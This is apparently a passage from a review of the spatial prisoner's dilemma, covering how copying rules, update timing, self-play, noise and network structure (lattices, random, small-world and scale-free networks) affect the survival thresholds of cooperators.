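| 10 | 74% | 0.3% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% |

The 1994 study covered b from 1 to 2 and the whole range of m. According to Nowak and Sigmund, it confirmed that cooperators survive at high b under the copy-the-best rule only if all players update at the same time. At lower b, they can survive with either timing. With m = 1, cooperators instead survive over a wider range of b when players update one at a time. That range is still small, because players deep inside a cluster of cooperators have high scores but no defecting neighbours to copy them.

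Cooperators can therefore die out under this rule even while they earn more on average than defectors, because the defectors next to them can score highly and spread no matter how badly defectors farther away are doing.

Nowak and Sigmund also report that cooperators can become extinct even when a lone cooperator has more than one offspring on average. With self-play, a lone cooperator scores 1 and its eight neighbours score b each. Under synchronous updating with m = 1, the expected number of cooperators in the next round is

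4/(1 + 5b) + 4/(1 + 3b) + 1/(1 + 8b).

The terms are for the four neighbours that share a side with the cooperator, the four diagonal neighbours and the cooperator's own cell. The total is about 1.6 at b = 1.1 and 1.3 at b = 1.5. But if larger clusters cannot grow much, a run of chance losses can still wipe out all the cooperators.

In another version, cells whose neighbours all score poorly may stay empty. Defectors that wipe out the cooperators around them then leave empty cells, which other cooperators move into. Cooperation therefore persists at m = 1 even when b is very large.

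### Why the zeros matter

The choice of zero point for the payoffs affects the outcome, as it does in Hauert's version of the proportional rule. If every payoff in the border example rises by 1, every score rises by 8. At m = 1, the chance that a border defector switches falls from 53% to 39%, and the chance that a border cooperator switches rises from 26% to 30%. The three defectors at the back, who scored 0 and could not be copied, now score 8 each and can be copied.

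The zeros in the weak matrix therefore affect whether cooperation can spread under this rule. Without self-play, a lone cooperator scores 0, so nobody can copy it at any m above 0. If every payoff rises by 1, the cooperator scores 8 and each of its neighbours scores 8 + b, so it has a reasonable chance of spreading.

### Which rules are sensitive to timing

Grilo and Correia point out that the 1994 study presented its results as pictures of the grid, which makes the effect of timing hard to measure. They ran simulations on an 80 × 80 grid with eight neighbours and no self-play, for ten values of b from 1.02 to 1.7 and eight values of m. They lowered α from 1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged 30 runs for each combination.

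As updating became less synchronous, cooperation generally fell when m was high and rose when m was low. At b = 1.02 and low m, cooperators came to dominate the grid over much of the range of α. Results for intermediate timing could not always be predicted from the two extremes. At m = 8 and b = 1.35, the cooperators' share was 23 percentage points lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, but the share at α = 0.1 differed from that at α = 1 by only about 2 points.

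In a later paper, *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia looked for the cause by comparing the proportional rule with one in which a player picks a random neighbour and copies it only if it scored more, with a probability that rises with the difference in score. Under the second rule, cooperation was almost the same at every α.

They then made each rule more like the other. When players could sometimes copy a neighbour with a lower score, the insensitive rule became sensitive to timing. When the proportional rule no longer allowed switches to the less successful strategy, it became much less sensitive, except when m was 10 or more. At such high m, players rarely switch to the less successful strategy anyway, and a strong tendency to copy the best neighbour seems to cause the remaining sensitivity.

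This helps to explain why Huberman and Glance and their critics could both be right. Under Nowak and May's rule, players always copy their best neighbour, so timing matters at some values of b. Under the proportional rule with m = 1, they often copy worse players, so timing also matters, but in the opposite direction.

### The Fermi rule

Most later work by physicists uses the Fermi rule, in which the chance of copying a random neighbour depends on Δ/K, where Δ is the neighbour's lead in score and K is the noise level. K sets how large a lead must be to reliably affect the choice. If the neighbour scored 0.5 more, the player copies it 99% of the time when K is 0.1, 73% when K is 0.5 and 51% when K is 10. If the neighbour scored 0.5 less, the chances are 1%, 27% and 49%.

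As K approaches 0, players always copy the neighbour they pick if it scored better than they did, and never if it scored worse. This still differs from copying the best neighbour, because players pick a neighbour at random. On a straight border where each player has four neighbours, a defector has only one cooperating neighbour and picks it only a quarter of the time, however high its score.

That difference can greatly affect cooperation. *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Robustness and fragility*, cites 2009 simulations by Roca and colleagues in which copying the best neighbour favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than any other rule they tried. For other rules, they found that "the beneficial effect of spatial lattices practically disappears" when one considers the whole range of T and S.

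The textbook chapter writes the Fermi rule with average payoffs per game and a parameter m in place of 1/K. With four games per player, K = 0.4 applied to total scores is equivalent to K = 0.1 applied to averages, which is m = 10 in the chapter's notation. A value of K is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to total or average scores.

### Extinction thresholds on the square lattice

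In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), Szabó and Tőke used the Fermi rule to study the weak game on grids of 200 × 200 to 1,000 × 1,000 cells with wrapped edges. Players updated in random order, and each also played against itself. They had four neighbours in one version and eight in the other.

With four neighbours and K = 0.1, the share of cooperators falls as b rises, reaching 51.5% at b = 1.4 and zero at b = 1.8472. The fall is steepest near b = 4/3 and b = 3/2, two of the thresholds in Nowak and May's deterministic game, and these drops become sharper as K gets smaller. At K = 0.5 the curve is smooth. Defectors die out below b = 1.2687, cooperators die out above b = 1.6644, and the two coexist in between.

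With eight neighbours, the value of b above which cooperators die out is below 1.4 at noise levels K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. In Nowak and May's deterministic game, which uses the same neighbourhood plus self-play, cooperators can still expand at any b up to 2. Szabó and Tőke attribute the difference to the straight borders along which cooperators advance in the deterministic game, since random updating soon makes those borders irregular.

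Cooperators near the extinction threshold live in scattered colonies that drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish. The process resembles an epidemic in which each infected person may infect a neighbour or recover. If infection is too slow compared with recovery, the disease dies out. Physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation. Just below the threshold b*, the share of cooperators is proportional to

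(b* − b)^β,

where β is about 0.58 on any two-dimensional grid. Szabó and Tőke measured 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5. Because β is less than 1, the curve becomes steeper as it approaches zero. Halving the distance to the threshold reduces the cooperators' share by only a third.

A similar transition occurs at K = 0.5 where the defectors die out. A defector among cooperators soon gains a defecting neighbour, and each then lowers the other's score. One of them switches back to cooperating and the other gains a new defecting neighbour, so a small "gang" of defectors wanders across the grid. Gangs that meet can merge, and a gang can disappear by chance. In the deterministic game, gangs stay in fixed positions, so their number depends on the starting arrangement. Under the Fermi rule, the long-run share of cooperators doesn't depend on the starting arrangement as long as both strategies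 survive.

### What self-play does to these thresholds

Self-play accounts for much of the cooperation that Szabó and Tőke found. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours scores n + 1, including the point from playing itself. On a grid with four neighbours, it would get the same score without self-play if R were 1.25 and S were 0.25, with T and P still b and 0. When b is above 1.25, these payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P, which makes the game a snowdrift game.

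A well-mixed population would also keep some cooperators if each player had four games and the extra point. Cooperators would earn 4x + 1 and defectors 4bx, where x is the cooperators' share. The two are equal at

x = 1/(4(b − 1)),

which is 50% at b = 1.5 and 37% at b = 1.67. On the grid with K = 0.5, cooperators are already extinct at b = 1.67, so there the grid eliminates cooperators that a well-mixed population would keep.

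Szabó and Fáth report that without self-play, cooperators die out above b = 1.07277 when each player has four neighbours and K = 0.4. Defectors die out only below b = 0.952, where there is no temptation to defect. Szabó and Tőke attribute the survival of full cooperation above b = 1 to random movement and irrational choices, but self-play seems essential, at least at similar noise levels.

Without self-play, the grid still helps cooperators, since in a well-mixed population they die out when b is above 1. But on the grid they survive only up to a b of about 1.07. Under Nowak and May's rule with four neighbours and no self-play, they can survive throughout the range from 1 to 2.

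Simple approximations can get the threshold badly wrong. The pair approximation tracks how often neighbouring players share a strategy but ignores larger patterns. Szabó and Fáth report that it predicts a threshold of 2 as K approaches 0, while simulations give 1. Approximations based on larger clusters come much closer. At K = 0.4, tracking blocks of nine players gives a threshold of 1.0661. Simulations near the threshold are also slow. At the time of the review, getting an accurate figure when only 1% of players cooperate could take several weeks on a PC.

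### Why the threshold falls to 1 at high noise

Szabó and Fáth show that, without self-play, the threshold on the square lattice is highest at an intermediate noise level K and falls to 1 as K approaches 0 or grows without limit. At b = 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.15. The threshold falls at high noise because of how strategies spread when copying is almost random, while its fall at low noise depends on the shape of the lattice.

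When K is very large, the chance of copying a neighbour is approximately

1/2 + Δ/(4K).

A mixed link joins a cooperator, which has n cooperating neighbours out of four, to a defector, which has n′. If the cooperator becomes a defector, the number of mixed links in the network changes by 2n − 4. If the defector becomes a cooperator, it changes by 4 − 2n′. The two switches are almost equally likely, so the expected change is zero only if n and n′ are equal on average. On a large grid, the number of mixed links changes very slowly once clusters have formed, so the two averages are almost exactly equal.

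Clustering therefore gives cooperators at the boundary only as many cooperating neighbours, on average, as the defectors they face. If that number is n, cooperators score n on average and defectors score bn. When b is above 1, defectors score higher, and even a tiny bias towards copying higher scorers eliminates cooperators from a large population in the long run.

At lower noise, the bias is strong enough to change the pattern. Isolated cooperators next to high-scoring defectors disappear quickly, while cooperators with many cooperating neighbours can convert neighbouring defectors. The remaining cooperators then have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they face, which can offset the temptation to defect when b is slightly above 1.

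### Learning from rewards

Players can also learn from their own payoffs without copying anyone. Weng and Lee simulated 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, each playing its four neighbours. A neural network shared by all the agents used each agent's last move and those of its neighbours to estimate the long-run value of cooperating and defecting. They trained the network for 95,000 steps, then tested it for 5,000.

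The agents chose between the two actions with a formula of the same form as the Fermi rule. The chance of defecting is

1/(1 + exp(−(Q_D − Q_C)/τ)),

where Q_D and Q_C are the estimated values of defecting and cooperating. The temperature τ plays the role of K, but the comparison is between an agent's own two options, not between two players' scores.

Cooperation collapsed as agents explored more, choosing more randomly early in training. The collapse was worst when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the collapse, so Weng and Lee attribute it partly to the shared network. Because they kept greed and fear equal, their results don't give a threshold for b.

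The tie between P and S would matter more to such agents than to players who copy. An agent whose neighbours all defect gets 0 in that round whichever action it chooses. Unless its choice affects later rounds, its estimated values for the two actions should be equal, so the agent would cooperate half the time at any temperature.

### The highest b at which cooperators survive

The table covers only the weak game. For synchronous copying of the highest scorer with eight neighbours, it gives the value of b at which clusters stop growing, although solid blocks can survive beyond that value.

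| Copying rule and timing | Neighbours | Self-play | Highest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer, all at once | 8 | yes | 2 |
| Highest scorer, all at once | 8 | no | 5/3 |
| Highest scorer, one at a time | 8 | yes | below 1.85 |
| Highest scorer, one at a time, few defectors at the start | 4 | no | 2 |
| Proportional rule with low m, a tenth of players at a time | 8 | no | at least 1.02 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1, one at a time | 4 | yes | 1.85 |
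| Fermi rule, K = 0.5, one at a time | 4 | yes | 1.66 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5, one at a time | 8 | yes | below 1.4 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.4, one at a time | 4 | no | 1.07 |
| Fermi rule, K without limit, one at a time | 4 | no | 1 |

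## How the network of contacts changes the effect of b

On a square lattice with very little noise, players who copy by the Fermi rule stop cooperating once b is barely above 1. If each player still has four neighbours but the network is made of triangles that touch only at their corners, cooperators survive up to b = 3/2. Networks in which a few players have very many neighbours can keep cooperation high up to b = 2, but only with a particular way of counting each player's score.

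### Four neighbours each

Szabó and colleagues compared the square lattice with two other flat lattices in which every player has four neighbours. In the first, players form cliques, groups of four who are all neighbours of each other, and each player has one more neighbour in another clique. In the second, the kagome lattice, each player belongs to two triangles, which share only that player.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, added two random networks of up to four million players. One has practically no triangles, and the other has the same kind of triangles as the kagome lattice, but joined at random. The table gives the extinction threshold, the b above which cooperators die out, for all five networks when players don't play against themselves.

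| Network | Share of a player's neighbour pairs who are linked | Threshold as K approaches 0 | Threshold as K rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | 1 | peaks at K ≈ 0.32, then falls towards 1 |
| Lattice of cliques | 1/2 | 1 | almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Random, no triangles | 0 | 1 | peaks at K ≈ 0.37, then falls towards 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | falls steadily |
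| Random triangles | 1/3 | 3/2 | falls steadily, but stays higher than on the kagome lattice |

Vukov and colleagues explain the figure of 3/2 by following a single triangle of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator earns 2. One of them, A, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, X and Y, who each earn b.

1. X compares itself with A and switches to cooperation, because 2 is more than b.
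2. X now earns only 1, so it will soon switch back. But A's score has risen to 3, while Y, who is next to both A and X, earns 2b.
3. If Y compares itself with A before X switches back, Y also starts cooperating, provided that 3 > 2b, or b < 3/2.

A, X and Y now form a second triangle of cooperators. X and Y each earn 2 and can start the same process in the triangles beyond them.

On the square lattice, the same first step can make an existing cooperator defect. Take a 2 × 2 block of cooperators, who earn 2 each, and suppose that the defector above the top-left cooperator switches. The top-left cooperator now earns 3, and the top-right cooperator still earns 2. But the defector above the top-right cooperator is now next to two cooperators and earns 2b, so at any b above 1, the top-right cooperator will defect if it compares itself with that defector. In the triangle, the defector who exploited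 the newcomer was also next to the cooperator who had gained from the switch, whereas here that defector is not next to the top-left cooperator.

Triangles don't help cooperation if they occur only within cliques. A cooperator can convert its neighbour in the next clique, but the new cooperator is then the only one in a clique with three defectors. It earns 1 while each defector earns b, and none of the defectors is connected to the cooperator that converted it.

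Szabó and colleagues therefore conjecture that cooperation survives at very low noise only if overlapping triangles span the whole network. Their early results for other lattices mostly agree. Cooperators survive on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, but die out on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. A ring in which everyone is linked to the two nearest players on each side is an exception, because it has triangles all the way round but switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as b rises.

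### Why loops matter more when there is more noise

Noise breaks up the triangles. At b = 1.2, a cooperator in an isolated triangle earns 2 and a defector beside it earns 1.2. When the cooperator compares itself with that defector, it switches to defection 0.03% of the time if the noise level K is 0.1, but 12% of the time if K is 0.4. Once one of the three cooperators defects, it earns 2.4 from the other two, who then earn 1 each.

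Above K ≈ 0.4, the random network without triangles has the highest threshold of the five. Cooperators there spread partly through mistakes, when a player copies a neighbour who earned less. Clusters that grow this way form branches. On a lattice, the branches soon meet again, and a defector caught between two of them exploits both and blocks their growth. On a network with few short loops, branches from the same cluster rarely meet. This is also why cooperators do better on the random triangles than on the kagome lattice, although separate clusters still hinder each other on both.

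On a random network, the cooperators' share just below b*, the threshold where cooperation ends, is proportional to b* − b. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore halves the share, whereas on a two-dimensional lattice it cuts the share by a third.

A high threshold doesn't guarantee a lot of cooperation at lower values of b. Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, compared the kagome lattice with the square lattice with eight neighbours. At K = 0.3, the kagome lattice had more cooperators when b was high and fewer when b was low. The lattices differ in the number of neighbours as well as in how triangles overlap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the triangles.

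Wu and Holme also reversed the direction of copying, so that a player tried to impose its strategy on a random neighbour instead of adopting that neighbour's. They kept the same Fermi formula. Cooperation was lower and died out at a lower b, even though everyone on a given lattice had the same number of neighbours. The direction matters because cooperators along an irregular border earn more on average than the defectors there. A defector that picks a neighbour to copy is therefore more likely to become a cooperator than one that waits for a cooperator to pick it.

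### Random networks when players copy the highest scorer

With Nowak and May's copying rule, a random network changes the value of b at which cooperation falls. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, Durán and Mulet gave every player the same number of neighbours and left out self-play, so the share of cooperators can jump only at the same values of b as on a lattice. With four neighbours it jumps at 4/3 and 3/2, and with five it jumps at 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3.

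Two of these fractions, z/(z − 1) and 3/2, matter most. When b is below z/(z − 1), a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns z, more than a defector with z − 1 cooperating neighbours, and cooperation is at its highest. When b is above 3/2, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns less than a defector with two, and cooperators become a small minority. If z is at least 5, the share of cooperators can fluctuate without settling when b is between these limits. Durán and Mulet found no such range with four neighbours, although the square lattice is chaotic when b is between 4/3 and 3/2, and they could not explain the difference.

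For eight neighbours, the limits are 8/7 and 3/2, compared with 8/5 and 5/3 on the grid. The limits of 8/7 and 3/2 fit Segovia-Martin's simulations on a random network, in which cooperation fell sharply as b passed each value.

When Durán and Mulet let the number of neighbours vary around an average, the separate ranges of b disappeared. A player with 11 neighbours adds jumps at values of b such as 11/10 and 11/9, and larger networks contain more such players. The number of jumps therefore grows without limit as the network grows, and the share of cooperators keeps fluctuating.

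### Small-world networks

A small-world network is mostly local, like a lattice, but has a few long-distance links that put any two players within a few steps of each other. Masuda and Aihara studied the weak game on such networks in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2003). They placed 3,600 players on either a ring or a 60 × 60 grid, with eight neighbours each, then rewired a share p of the links at random without changing anyone's number of neighbours. All players updated at the same time by copying the highest scorer.

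Rewiring the ring completely cuts the average distance between two players from about 225 steps to about 4. It also cuts the share of a player's neighbour pairs who are themselves linked from 64% to 0.2%. Shorter distances speed up whatever is spreading, while the loss of local clusters hurts cooperators. With 98% cooperators at the start, Masuda and Aihara found three ranges of b:

- When b is small, nearly everyone cooperates whatever the value of p.
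- From about 1.3 to 2.3, the outcome depends heavily on p, and more rewiring means fewer cooperators.
- When b is larger still, cooperators die out at every p.

These values seem to include self-play. At b = 1.7, starting from half cooperators, the grid without rewiring ends up mostly cooperative. This can't happen without self-play, because large clusters of cooperators would stop growing once b reaches 5/3.

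Masuda and Aihara call small-world networks optimal because at b = 1.7 they reach a high level of cooperation quickly. However, the network without rewiring ends with the highest share of cooperators, and at b = 3 the shortcuts created by rewiring make cooperators disappear sooner.

### Players placed off a lattice

de Oliveira and Szolnoki (2021), in *Social dilemmas in off-lattice populations*, scattered players at random over a square with sides of length 1 and wrapped edges, and let each play everyone within a fixed distance. They used the weak matrix and the Fermi rule with one change. A player who switches strategy disappears, and a new player with the copied strategy appears at a random spot near the model. The players' positions therefore shift as strategies spread.

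Cooperators died out at about b = 1.03 with 7,500 players but were still dominant at that value with 2,500. De Oliveira and Szolnoki attribute the difference to empty space. In a sparse population, a patch of cooperators can drift out of range of every defector, leaving its members with no defector to copy. The patch can then survive high values of b without having to outcompete defectors.

Crowding also gives each player more neighbours. With an interaction distance of 0.05, used in some of the simulations, a player has on average about 20 neighbours in the smaller population and 59 in the larger one. More neighbours bring the game closer to a well-mixed population, where cooperators always die out, so isolation may not explain the whole difference.

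More noise also helped cooperators at high b, which happens on neither the kagome nor the square lattice over the whole range of K. De Oliveira and Szolnoki again point to isolation, since noise slows the defectors' initial spread and gives patches of cooperators time to separate. At b = 1.015, a population of 5,000 swung repeatedly between almost full cooperation and almost full defection, while a square lattice of the same size stayed much steadier. Single runs are therefore a poor guide, and de Oliveira and Szolnoki averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

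### Hubs

In a scale-free network, most players have only a few neighbours, but a small number of players, called hubs, have very many. The standard method, from Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds players one at a time and links each new player to existing players with a probability proportional to the number of links those players already have. The share of players with k neighbours then falls roughly as 1/k³.

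In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported high cooperation on such networks over the whole range of b from 1 to 2. Their networks had 10,000 players, and each player's score was the total from all its games. A player picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had scored more, copied it with probability

(difference in scores)/(b × k),

where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours. In later work with Tom Lenaerts, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that the more unequal the numbers of neighbours, the more cooperation there was in every dilemma they tested.

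Hubs play more games than players with fewer links. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and b = 1.5. The hub scores 25 if it cooperates and 37.5 if it defects. A neighbour with four links can score at most 6, so either kind of hub far outscores its neighbours, who tend to copy it. Once they have all done so, the cooperating hub's score rises to 50 and the defecting hub's falls to 0.

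Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, report that when a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are neighbours, the defecting hub switches to cooperation and the players around it follow. In one of their runs at b = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 rounds, and the overall share of cooperators jumped soon afterwards.

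Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) point out in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that the copying formula gives hubs a further advantage. A cooperator with three defecting neighbours who earn 3b each is certain to switch to defection at its next update. With six such neighbours, the probability is only one half, because the formula divides by the larger number of links. They find this counterintuitive, since having more defecting neighbours should not make a cooperator less likely to switch.

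Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, reproduced Santos and Pacheco's results and then changed the copying rule. When all players simultaneously copied the highest scorer, cooperation was still high but much less reliable. At b = 1.8, cooperation never recovered from its initial drop in about a fifth of the runs.

Updating in random order gave more cooperation, the opposite of what Huberman and Glance found on the grid. If a defecting hub is surrounded by cooperators and everyone updates together, all its neighbours copy it in a single round. If they update one at a time, the first few to defect lower the hub's score, so the rest have less reason to copy it.

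Cooperation on these networks can also depend on very few players. Tomassini and colleagues waited for a stable state at b = 1.8 and then switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection. With Santos and Pacheco's copying rule, about one run in six did not return to its earlier level of cooperation. Switching a few players chosen at random had no lasting effect.

### Totals, averages and the cost of a link

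A hub can outscore its neighbours by a wide margin only if each player's score is the total from all its games. If the score is the average per game, a cooperating hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 1, the same as a cooperator whose only neighbour cooperates, and less than the b earned by a defector who meets only cooperators.

Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from one way of scoring to the other, using

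w × total + (1 − w) × average.

With w = 1, cooperators dominated over the whole range of b. Their share fell steadily as w decreased, and at w = 0 they were nearly extinct for every b above 1.2, much as on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Tomassini and colleagues found a similar steady decline when they divided the total payoff by increasing powers of the number of neighbours.

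Hubs kept much of their influence until w was nearly 0. At w = 0.1, a hub with 100 cooperating neighbours scores 10.9, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours scores 1.65 at b = 1.5. In the simulations, strategies spread mainly from players with many links to players with few at every w above 0, and in the opposite direction at w = 0. Cooperators also held most of the hubs until w was close to 0, but they lost them to defectors more often as w fell, so they could not hold them long enough to spread cooperation.

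In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) kept total scores but charged each player a cost h for every game. This changes the payoffs of the weak matrix to 1 − h, b − h, −h and −h, but doesn't change what anyone gains by defecting. Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players, who had eight neighbours on average, with random networks in which everyone had exactly eight.

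| Cost per link, h | Values of b at which the scale-free network has more cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | the whole range |
| 0.3 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | none |

On the random network, the cost h had no effect. On the scale-free network, players with more links earned more when h was below about 0.24. Above that value they earned less, so hubs began to copy their neighbors.

When h was 2 or more, about half the players were still cooperating after 5,000 rounds at every b. Masuda shows that this happened because strategies changed slowly, not because cooperation succeeded at high b. Players with few links lose the least, so they hardly ever switch, and some kept their starting strategy for more than 300,000 rounds.

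### Why adding a constant changes who gets copied

A cost of h per link subtracts h from all four payoffs, so a hub loses more in total than a leaf, a player with a single link.

Suppose a cooperating hub has five neighbours, two cooperators and three defectors. One of the defectors is a leaf whose only neighbour is the hub. With b = 1.5, the hub earns 2 and the leaf earns 1.5.

| Payoffs | Hub's score | Leaf's score | Who copies whom |
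|---|---|---|---|
| Weak matrix, totals | 2 | 1.5 | leaf may copy hub |
| 1 added to every payoff, totals | 7 | 2.5 | leaf may copy hub |
| 0.5 subtracted from every payoff, totals | −0.5 | 1 | hub may copy leaf |
| Weak matrix, averages | 0.4 | 1.5 | hub may copy leaf |

Subtracting more than 0.125 from every payoff reverses the order of the two players' totals. In general, adding *a* to every payoff changes the difference between two players' totals by *a* times the difference in their numbers of links. Using average payoffs instead of totals, as in Schweitzer and colleagues' model, avoids this.

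Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't always help cooperators, because it also protects defecting hubs. Suppose a defecting hub has five neighbours and only one cooperates, so the hub earns 1.5. That cooperator has three links, two of them to other cooperators, and earns 2, so the hub may copy it. If every payoff rises by 1, the hub earns 6.5 and the cooperator earns 5, so the hub no longer has a reason to switch. The failure of defecting hubs, which is half of the explanation for cooperation on scale-free networks, therefore depends on mutual defection paying exactly 0.

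Simulations show both effects. When Tomassini and colleagues subtracted 1 from every payoff, cooperation fell. When they added 5, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with widespread defection, as one would expect if the outcome depends on which strategy occupies the hubs first. Luthi and colleagues shifted the payoffs of a snowdrift game up or down by 1. Scale-free networks had less cooperation than square lattices after the downward shift, and little more than random networks after the upward shift.

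Setting P to 0 is therefore more than a choice of scale when scores are totalled on an unequal network, because it assumes that a defector neither gains nor loses by meeting another defector. Masuda concludes that two-strategy games in this setting need three parameters instead of two. Santos and Pacheco's result covers the whole range of b, but for only one value of the third parameter.

### Which way of scoring is right

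There are arguments for both ways of scoring. Tomassini and colleagues accept that people with more contacts often earn more, which favours totals. But someone with many contacts probably has less time for each, and keeping up a relationship can take resources, which favours averages. They add that if forming links had also taken resources, the network would probably not have grown hubs so freely.

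Luthi and colleagues propose a compromise between total and average payoffs. They subtract the amount a player could have guaranteed itself from each game's payoff, then add up the results. In a prisoner's dilemma that amount is P, since a defector never gets less. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the guaranteed amount equally, so the constant no longer affects the outcome, and hubs can still earn more than leaves. In simulations with 4,900 players and values of P from 0 to 1, the scale-free network had less cooperation with these scores than with totals, but more than with averages.

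In the weak game the guaranteed amount is 0, so the new scores equal the plain totals and Santos and Pacheco's setup needs no change. However, the proposal doesn't answer Masuda's objection. If every link costs h, the guaranteed amount is −h, and subtracting it cancels the cost. Cancelling the cost makes sense if players compare only how well they played, but not if the cost reduces the income that others see when deciding whom to copy. Whether to subtract the guaranteed amount therefore depends on what a score represents in the population being modelled, which can't be determined from b alone.

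*Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early reply to Santos and Pacheco, found that results on scale-free networks also depend strongly on how players update their strategies, so the network itself matters less.

More recent work has moved away from the view that scale-free networks generally promote cooperation. In 2026, Segovia-Martin found stars of cooperators on a random network. These stars survive for the same reason as a cooperating hub, although their centres have no more links than other players. This suggests that a centre surrounded by its imitators protects cooperators, and that unequal numbers of links mainly make such centres stronger and more common.

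*NetworkGames* (2025) used language models with assigned personalities as players. The models cooperated most on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, in all three games tested: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. On scale-free networks, they cooperated only about half the time in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* found that people also did not cooperate more on networks where players have different numbers of neighbours.

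## What changes when P is raised above S

Raising P slightly above S turns the weak game into a strict prisoner's dilemma. Most outcomes on a grid then change gradually, because the thresholds between them are continuous at P = S. Nowak and May's shifting patterns are the most fragile. With eight neighbours and no self-play, the range of b that produces them disappears once P reaches a sixteenth of the reward.

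### How much punishment the patterns tolerate

These patterns need cooperators to advance along straight edges while defectors advance at corners. With all four payoffs written out, the edge condition is

5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

and the corner condition is

5T + 3P > 8R.

If R is 1 and S is 0, both conditions hold when T is between (8 − 3P)/5 and (5 − 5P)/3. Raising P lowers both limits, but the upper one falls almost three times as fast, and they meet at P = 1/16. If S falls instead and P stays at 0, the lower limit stays at 8/5 and the upper one is 5/3 + S, so they meet at S = −1/15. The two meeting points are the same game after rescaling, with greed Dg = 0.6 and fear Dr = 1/15.

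In terms of greed and fear, the two conditions are

3/5 < Dg < 2/3 − Dr.

No donation game can meet both conditions, because Dg = Dr in a donation game, so its greed would have to be both above 3/5 and below 1/3.

The same arithmetic works for the other common versions of the grid. With self-play, the numbers of games at the edge change to 6 and 3, and the corner defector competes with a score of 9R. With four neighbours, defectors spread at the tips of lines if 3T + P > 4R, and cooperators retake cells if 3R + S > 2T + 2P. These limits are calculated from the scores, not taken from simulations.

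| Version | Range of b when P = S | Fear at which it closes | Same limit as a value of P, with R = 1 and S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neighbours, no self-play | 8/5 to 5/3 | 1/15 | 1/16 |
| Eight neighbours, self-play | 9/5 to 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Four neighbours, no self-play | 4/3 to 3/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

For any particular b, the tolerance is usually smaller than the table suggests. At b = 1.85 with self-play, the edge stops moving once P reaches 0.075. At b = 1.65 without self-play, P = 0.01 is enough to stop it. The small positive P that May allows might therefore have to be less than a hundredth of the reward.

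Once fear passes the closing point, there is a range of greed in which neither side can expand. In the donation game with Dg = Dr = 0.5 and eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border scores 3.5 and the defector opposite scores 4.5, so cooperators do not advance. A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors scores 7.5, less than the 8 of a cooperator further out, so defectors do not advance either.

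*Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* calls the tied game a "boundary game" and says it represents the general prisoner's dilemma poorly because it contains no fear. The paper favours the donation game but uses the tied game to reproduce Nowak and May's results. With the paper's eight neighbours and self-play, a donation game cannot let defectors win at corners and cooperators win along edges, because the first requires greed above 4/5 and the second requires greed below 1/2.

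### The line P = S on maps of the plane

Hauert's 2002 study simulated games with R = 1, P = 0, and S and T each ranging from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.2. Each grid had 51 × 51 players and started with either 20% or 80% cooperators. After 24 generations, Hauert averaged the share of cooperators over another 24, and repeated this ten times for each pair of values.

The weak game is the vertical line S = 0 on this map. Hauert compares the results with two conditions for the growth of a cluster of cooperators:

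- with four neighbours, its corners can grow if T < 2 + 2S;
- with eight neighbours, its edges can grow if T < S + 5/3.

Under the copy-the-best rule, these lines roughly mark where cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma. They stay straight as they cross S = 0, at T = 2 and T = 5/3, so the limits on T fall steadily as S drops below 0. The strict game therefore has less room for cooperation than the weak game. At S = −0.2, for instance, the two limits are 1.6 and 1.47.

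Hauert's map is too coarse to show what happens to the chaotic patterns. With eight neighbours and S = 0, these patterns occur only when T is between 1.6 and 1.667. The simulations include T = 1.6, where payoffs tie, and T = 1.8, but no values in between.

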